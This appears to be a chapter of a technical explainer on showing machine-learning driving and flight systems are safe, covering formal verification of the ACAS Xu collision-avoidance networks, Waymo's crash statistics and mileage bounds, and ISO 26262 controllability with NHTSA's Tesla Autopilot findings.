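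The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. It flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. The certified system looks up its advice in large tables, but researchers trained neural networks to replace the lookup table in an early prototype. These networks later became a standard test problem for verification tools.

### From a table to 45 networks

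The designers of ACAS Xu computed its advice in advance. They scored every possible manoeuvre in every situation, weighing the danger of a collision against the disruption of a needless alert. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table was hundreds of gigabytes in size. Removing some entries where the scores varied smoothly left 120 million situations with five scores each, or a little over 2 GB. But existing certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

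Seven inputs describe a situation: the distance and direction from the drone to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

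Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which needed only 2.4 MB. Because a small error in a score can change which advisory is chosen, they penalised errors that favoured the wrong advisory more heavily. This raised the network's agreement with the table in situations that called for a turn from 72–74% under ordinary training to 90–94%. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. They solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation, and running only the one that applied. Together, the 45 networks needed less than 3 MB.

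In 10 million simulated encounters, there were about 145 near-collisions per million with the final networks and about 147 with the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table. These are good averages, but a network could still give bad advice throughout a small region of inputs that few simulations reach.

### How a proof works

Formal verification can rule out such a region. Engineers write a property in two parts: a constraint on the inputs and a constraint on the outputs. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In the networks that researchers verified, the advisory with the lowest score wins. If *X* is the set of situations that the property covers, the requirement is

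*y*(clear) > min(*y*(weak left), *y*(weak right), *y*(strong left), *y*(strong right)) for every *x* in *X*.

A verification program searches for a counterexample, which is a situation in *X* where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds for every situation in *X*, including those that nobody has simulated. If it finds one, engineers can examine that specific encounter.

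The network's hidden nodes make the search hard. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which calculates a weighted sum *z* of the values from the previous layer and passes on max(0, *z*). If *z* is positive, the node is active and passes on *z*. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so once the program has assumed a state for every node, it only has to solve a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers do quickly. Considering a node's two states separately is called a case split.

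A toy network shows the procedure. Its one input, *x*, is the intruder's sideways position in kilometres, negative to the left and positive to the right. It has two hidden nodes:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*).

The score for "clear of conflict" is 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂, the score for turning is always 0.8, and the network gives the advisory with the lower score. The property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is within 0.5 km on either side. In any counterexample, *h*₁ + *h*₂ would be at least 0.7.

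Simple bounds do not settle the matter. Each hidden node can reach 0.5, so for all the bounds show, their sum could be as high as 1. Splitting on *h*₁ does settle it:

- If *x* ≥ 0, then *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = 0. A counterexample needs *x* ≥ 0.7, but *x* is at most 0.5.
- If *x* ≤ 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = −*x*. A counterexample needs *x* ≤ −0.7, but *x* is at least −0.5.

Neither case is possible, so the property holds. If the engineers extend the property to 0.8 km, the first case becomes possible. At *x* = 0.75, for instance, "clear of conflict" scores 0.75 and beats the turn.

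Two nodes have four combinations of states, but two cases were enough here because fixing the state of *h*₁ also fixed that of *h*₂. Checking larger networks depends on such reductions in cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### From hours to seconds

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented the first method that could handle networks of this size. The method first finds values that satisfy the linear equations, even if the outputs of some ReLU nodes are not max(0, *z*). It then repairs those nodes, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. As it runs, it also narrows the range of values that each node can take. After it had split on about 10% of the nodes, this narrowing often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

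The table shows some of the results from 2017.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Held for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Held for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Held for the one network tested | 5 hours |
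| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct this. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder was distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The team judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the property.

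Verification tools are now far faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding 47 counterexamples. One of the three, PyRAT, solved each of the first 45 queries in under three seconds. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware. Another of the three, Vibecheck, came second in the overall competition. Its makers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

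The tools can also handle some much larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the required property in all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though it solved only 38 of 60 queries in a set chosen to include very hard ones. Most queries about image classifiers are about whether small changes to the pixels can change the label. A proof that they cannot does not show that the label is correct.

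The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verification methods model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Aircraft computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. If a node adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, the true sum is 1. In the common 32-bit format, however, the first two numbers add up to 16,777,216 after rounding, so a program that adds the numbers in that order gets 0. A program that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. A proof that the node's output is always above 0.5 would be correct for real numbers but wrong for the first program.

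The example is extreme, and in a typical network rounding would matter only where two scores are almost equal. But counterexamples can occur there. Ladner and colleagues wrote a special rule for such cases, because the same network's output can fall on different sides of a limit depending on the software that runs it. Under this rule, a counterexample that violates the output limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns its tool full points, but does not count as proof that a rival tool was wrong.

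Reluplex had the same weakness. It checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected itself when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this was no guarantee. One remedy is to account for rounding in the proof, as PyRAT can when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also require the winning score to be lower than the others by more than any possible rounding error.

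### Collisions that the properties did not rule out

Each of these properties covers a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions combined with the movement of two aircraft. A network that always advises a turn when an intruder is ahead can still advise the wrong direction, or reverse its advice a few seconds later. Verifying the network alone therefore does not show that the whole system is safe. Closed-loop verification addresses this by analysing the network together with the aircraft it controls.

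Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to see whether the encounter could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. A collision here means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have lost vertical separation.

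The search found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the drone was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. When it switched, the intruder's direction had just passed directly behind the drone, where the angle jumps from −180° to 180°. This moved one of the network's inputs from one end of its range to the other, although almost nothing had physically changed.

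Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no drone flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Bak and Tran also proved the system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, provided that it rounds its inputs in the same way. The proof took 32 minutes, but it is of little use for most drones because 1,000 feet per second, about 1,100 km/h, is faster than an airliner cruises. The study tested the networks and not the table they imitate, so some of the faults may come from the table.

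### Guarding the network in flight

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and check its advice during the flight. A run-time monitor sits between the network and the autopilot, along with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. Let *S* be the set of situations in which the backup can still prevent a collision, whatever the intruder does within stated limits. If *s* is the current situation and *a* the network's advice, the monitor calculates Reach(*s*, *a*), every situation that could exist one second later. It accepts the advice only if

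Reach(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*,

meaning that all those situations lie in *S*. Otherwise the backup takes over.

A flight that begins in *S* stays there, because both the backup and any advice that passes the check keep it there. This argument does not depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining. The monitor in SMIRK was a second neural network that mistook construction workers for anomalies. The monitor here relies on the physics of flight, although it still needs accurate sensors.

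The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough to avoid a collision, so it sometimes raises a false alarm and overrides advice that would have been safe. Suppose the drone and the intruder approach head-on at 300 feet per second each. A backup turning at 3 degrees per second needs about eight seconds to move 500 feet sideways, so it has to start when the aircraft are about 5,000 feet apart. The monitor checks once a second, which adds 600 feet. If the sensors' distance readings can be off by 500 feet, the monitor has to switch at about 6,100 feet, and earlier still if the intruder might turn. Each of these allowances increases the number of false alarms.

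Dangerous advice is also rare, so most interventions will be unnecessary even if the monitor is fairly accurate. If the network gives dangerous advice in one encounter in 10,000 and the monitor intervenes needlessly in 1% of the rest, there will be about 100 needless interventions for every justified one. An unnecessary turn can disrupt traffic or lead the drone towards a third aircraft.

A related proposal, the "safety net", keeps parts of the original table for regions where the network is known to be unreliable. The system chooses between the two by checking whether the situation is on a list. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) puts the memory needed at 65 MB or more for each of the system's five tables, one for each previous advisory. The total of at least 325 MB defeats the purpose of compressing the tables.

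### Doing without the network

Boniol and colleagues replaced the network with binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that share identical branches. Because large regions of the tables contain the same advice, this shrank each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB. The team compared the resulting program with every entry in the table and confirmed that no advisory had changed. However, the diagrams do not store the scores that ACAS Xu needs to combine its advice about several intruders, so for now they can handle only one intruder at a time.

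The team also used the diagrams to check the 2017 properties against the tables, and several did not hold. Katz and colleagues had proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The tables give the same advice for three of the five previous advisories but not for the other two. In those two cases, either the tables or the property must be wrong, and only someone who understands flying can decide which.

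The networks also matched these tables poorly on the entries that mattered most, those that called for a turn. Five sampled networks agreed with only 57–70% of these entries, compared with 92–99% of the entries for "clear of conflict". These tables are larger than the one Julian and colleagues used for training, which may explain part of the gap.

ACAS Xu is unusual in having an exact table to fall back on. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem the industry wants to solve with machine learning because conventional engineering cannot readily solve it. That task has no such table and no exact property for a verifier to check.

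### What certification would require

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as the standard way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It relies on tracing requirements to code and on structural test coverage, which reveals little about a neural network.

An ACAS Xu network could meet even the targets for level A, the strictest level, almost immediately. A single encounter normally activates some of the 300 ReLUs and not others, so one test can execute every line of a simple program for the network and produce both outcomes of its comparison with zero. In the decision-diagram program, by contrast, the branches correspond to actual distinctions in the advice.

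EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, developed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. It draws much of the evidence from the data and training rather than the code. Developers define an operational design domain, show that the data cover it, and test the trained model on separate data. They also have to show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. Rounding errors, for example, could make the two differ.

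These ideas are not yet binding rules. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A drone that avoided collisions without a pilot would probably need further rules. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented NPA 2025-07 and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

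Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee set up in 2019 by SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, a European one. The standard is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. A draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

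The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning. A frozen model doesn't change after training, and supervised learning means training on examples with known answers. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions, since they are frozen and learned from the scores in the table. A network that learned to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulator, would not qualify. EUROCAE planned a separate document on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

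## Driverless taxis and the mileage needed to show they are safe

Much of the evidence for a driverless taxi's safety comes from driving it and counting the crashes, because nobody can prove mathematically that it will avoid collisions. The taxi has to interpret whole street scenes, and its developer keeps updating the software, whereas an ACAS Xu network has to consider only seven numbers and never changes after training.

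Waymo has the largest public record of this kind. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has carried the public in driverless taxis since 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### What a clean record proves

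Suppose a car has the same small probability λ of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λ*n*). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

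A million miles without a fatal crash therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above three per million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this bound to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its fatality rate is no higher, a driverless fleet must drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

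One death raises the requirement considerably. The upper limit becomes 4.74 / *n* after one death and 6.30 / *n* after two, which means 435 million and 578 million miles. It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the true rate of the cars, the mileage is roughly

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The table shows some of Kalra and Paddock's results.

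| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that a rate 20% lower is better | 11 billion | 161 million |

A large improvement is easier to demonstrate. Two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars kill people at a lower rate than human drivers do. If their true rate were a fifth of the human rate, they would have an 87% chance of achieving that result.

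Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they released the cars. Waymo accumulated most of its mileage after release, with paying passengers. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed, but their calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to assess fatalities separately in the cities where it operates.

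### Why aircraft makers cannot test their way to safety

The same arithmetic had already made it impractical to show by testing that flight software is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one test unit, or 114 years with ten thousand units running at the same time.

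Developers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement, as reliability growth models do. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. By extrapolation, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

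Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, after 40 failures the testing time was 22 times the average time between failures achieved by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

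Standards do not yet fully reflect this result. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Driverless cars have an easier safety target than aircraft systems because human drivers crash fairly often. At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is one per 3.7 million hours of driving. Butler and Finelli's aircraft system is allowed to fail only once in 10 billion hours, which is about 2,700 times stricter. A large taxi fleet might therefore drive enough to show that it matches the human death rate, but no realistic amount of flying could show that the aircraft system meets its target.

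### Adding what engineers already know

The 3 / *n* bound leaves out everything engineers learned about a car before it went on the road. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior probability and update it with the mileage.

Suppose a fleet's fatality rate is either the human rate λ₀ or a tenth of it, λ₁. After *n* miles without a death,

odds of the lower rate = prior odds × e^((λ₀ − λ₁)*n*).

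If design evidence makes engineers 90% sure of the lower rate, their prior odds are 9 to 1. To be 95% sure, they need odds of 19 to 1, which they would reach after 76 million miles without a death. If they start only 50% sure, they need 300 million miles without a death, more than the 275 million that the simple bound requires. A death is ten times as likely at the human rate, so each death divides the odds by ten. After one death, even engineers who started 90% sure would need 311 million miles in total.

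The prior therefore has a large effect on the result, and a developer has an obvious interest in choosing an optimistic one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits them. For a clean record, that distribution is the two-rate example above.

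Both this paper and its successor, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), find that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. Someone has to examine the design, the simulations and the closed-course tests to decide whether 90% is reasonable, because the mathematics cannot establish this.

### The 82% comparison

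Waymo's analysis covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It defines an injury crash as one in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of fault. The taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. At these rates, the taxis had about 183 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent than the human benchmark, and crashes that set off an airbag were 82% less frequent.

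The improvement varies a lot by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Almost half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions. The table does not show whether the taxi hit the other car or was hit by it.

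Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals, which it calculates by treating crashes as independent random events. If the benchmark is exact, the interval for the reduction in injury crashes, based on 183 crashes, runs from about 79% to 85%. The interval for the 95% reduction in serious injuries is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either result. A biased benchmark would be a better explanation, but the intervals do not account for that possibility.

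### Which humans to compare with

The benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Comparing a fleet with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

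Many crashes are never reported, so Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human drivers' injury crash rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The location adjustment matters too, because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close (0.67 and 0.86), so most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles comes from the difference in human drivers' crash rates.

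Comparing the taxis with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, is more contentious. This shows what happens if driverless taxis replace average driving, but not whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The crash rate of such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Insurance claims provide partial evidence that driverless taxis are safe. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reduction was still 90% against drivers of the newest cars, so newer cars explain little of the advantage. The benchmark also ignores the time of day, which probably understates Waymo's advantage.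 Crash rates are higher at night, and Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo drives proportionally about four times as many overnight miles as the average person.

### Who did the counting

Waymo's employees designed most of these comparisons. They published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and put the data online, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The crash reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which can act against a company that leaves any out.

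The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

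The results varied more by city than this agreement suggests. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Its San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, though it covers an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries.

Even this study is not fully independent, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS used mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily, and could not calculate crash rates for other operators, such as Cruise, which withdrew its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian in 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types. If Waymo's figures are right, intersection and single-vehicle crashes should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes, and the paper's results are consistent with this. But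 the mix of crash types does not show how often the cars crash. IIHS concluded that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo's total combines miles driven with every version of its software. The company argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate anyway. The claim about recent miles is true to a degree. The total was about 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's data, so the cars drove almost a fifth of the latest total in the next three months.

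A new version of the driving software has no mileage of its own when it is released. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fault could make the system. The old version's record is evidence that the new one is safe only to the extent that engineers can show the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues accounted for updates by fitting reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often Waymo's test drivers took over. Using such models means assuming that future updates will resemble past ones.

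Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. If a software update doubled that rate, it would take roughly 15 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The fleet drives that far in about four weeks at its spring 2026 pace. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes would take roughly 900 million miles, or more than four years at that pace, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

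Developers can gather some evidence earlier by running a new component in shadow mode, in which it processes real scenes without controlling the car. Herd and colleagues call these runs "safe probes". The runs work well for testing whether a network detects pedestrians, but less well for testing how it drives, because other road users respond to what the car actually does.

### The safety case and its auditors

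A new release cannot be approved on mileage alone, so developers need other evidence that it is safe. Under UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, the developer prepares a safety case. According to the National Academies, the case documents design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations, and the developer has to keep it up to date. UL 4600 does not set a required crash rate or number of test miles.

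Waymo's safety case has the top-level goal of an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operations. Before a release, staff test the candidate software against acceptance criteria for each group, which Waymo has published in a paper. After release, Waymo uses crash statistics to check whether the approval process works, but says they do not establish what is "safe enough".

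Waymo's safety outcomes are unusually easy for outsiders to audit, but its decisions to approve software releases are much harder to check. Outsiders can compare the crash counts with federal reports, and peer reviewers have assessed the statistical methods. Waymo also cites an independent audit which found that its remote assistance programme, whose staff respond when a car asks for help with a confusing scene, follows industry best practice. But these checks provide little evidence about whether a particular software release meets the criteria in the safety case, or whether the criteria are strict enough. To answer those questions, outsiders would need access to the test results for each release.

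### Construction zones and the limits of an average

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its taxis had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that taxis had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

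Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. The order applied only to California, but Waymo also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped the company's freeway rides in California.

None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Even a freeway crash rate would not have included these events, because a taxi that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes. The DMV acted on the hazard before any worker was hit.

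Averages also give rare situations little weight. Suppose construction closures account for one mile in 10,000, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%, far less than the uncertainty in Waymo's figures. The averages in SMIRK's test results hid the case of the construction worker in much the same way.

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet runs nearly the same software and may repeat the same mistake, as the three taxis that entered the same closure may have done. The crash statistics rest on the assumption that crashes are independent, but a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions could cause no crashes for years and then several in a day.

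The ban may also do harm, since some passengers will travel in human-driven cars instead. Without a freeway comparison, we don't know whether that makes them safer. But the order restricts only the conditions in which the DMV found the problem, and it lets Waymo continue on city streets, where the evidence is much better. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

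The zero-failure bound, applied to closures instead of miles, gives a rough idea of how much evidence would convincingly show that a correction worked. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without an incursion, with no material change to the software during that time.

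## Taking over and stopping: Tesla Autopilot and the Cruise crash

Until a developer corrects a fault in driving software, something else has to keep the fault from hurting anyone. Cars with a driver usually rely on the driver to take over, as Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, does. Driverless taxis, such as those formerly run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), have to prevent harm by themselves, normally by stopping. Investigators have documented failures of both approaches in unusual detail.

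### How ISO 26262 grades controllability

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines controllability in terms of people. It is the ability of the driver, or anyone else involved, to avoid harm by reacting in time. Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation, such as the power steering failing on a motorway bend, and grade three things:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
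- Exposure, which is how often cars are in that situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (more than about a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (hard or impossible to control).

The three grades set the automotive safety integrity level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). If none of the grades is zero, engineers can add them to find the level. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The table shows the results for the highest severity and exposure.

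| Controllability | People who would avoid harm | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, easily controllable | At least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90–99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3, hard to control | Under 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

A carmaker that can count on the driver may therefore develop the same function to a level two steps less strict, such as B instead of D. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is 10 per billion hours at level D, compared with 100 at level B.

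The grade is a prediction about how people will behave in a car that may not exist yet. If the finished system makes its drivers less attentive, a C1 hazard can become a C3 hazard without any change to the hardware or software. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a lorry falls under ISO 21448, which SMIRK's safety case followed. Engineers using that standard still have to ask whether the driver could prevent a crash.

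### The task that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that prediction tends to be too optimistic. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator of an automated plant still has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators build up by controlling it. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Drivers have only seconds to work out what is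 happening, whereas operators in the industrial plants Bainbridge mainly wrote about may have minutes.

This can cancel out an improvement in the software. The crash rate is roughly the rate of dangerous software errors multiplied by the probability that the driver fails to correct one. If the software makes such an error every 10,000 miles and drivers fail to correct 1% of them, there is one crash per million miles. If better software makes one only every 100,000 miles, but drivers trust it more and fail to correct 10% of them, the crash rate is the same.

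Human backup is still of some use if Bainbridge is right, because even an inattentive driver will correct some errors. How many errors the driver corrects depends partly on the system's design, and Autopilot's design was the subject of a long federal investigation.

### What NHTSA found in the Autopilot crashes

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. It is a Level 2 system, meaning the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened its investigation in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles and crews at the scenes of earlier incidents.

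NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | – |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | – |
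| Tesla was using FSD Beta, a more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or was irrelevant | 81 | 7 |
| Cause unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | – |

NHTSA set aside 377 of the 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had no clear role or the cause was unclear, so the total overstates Autopilot's part. The most serious group was the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49.

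Most of these drivers had time to act. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59, and for at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 145 metres in five seconds. In 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

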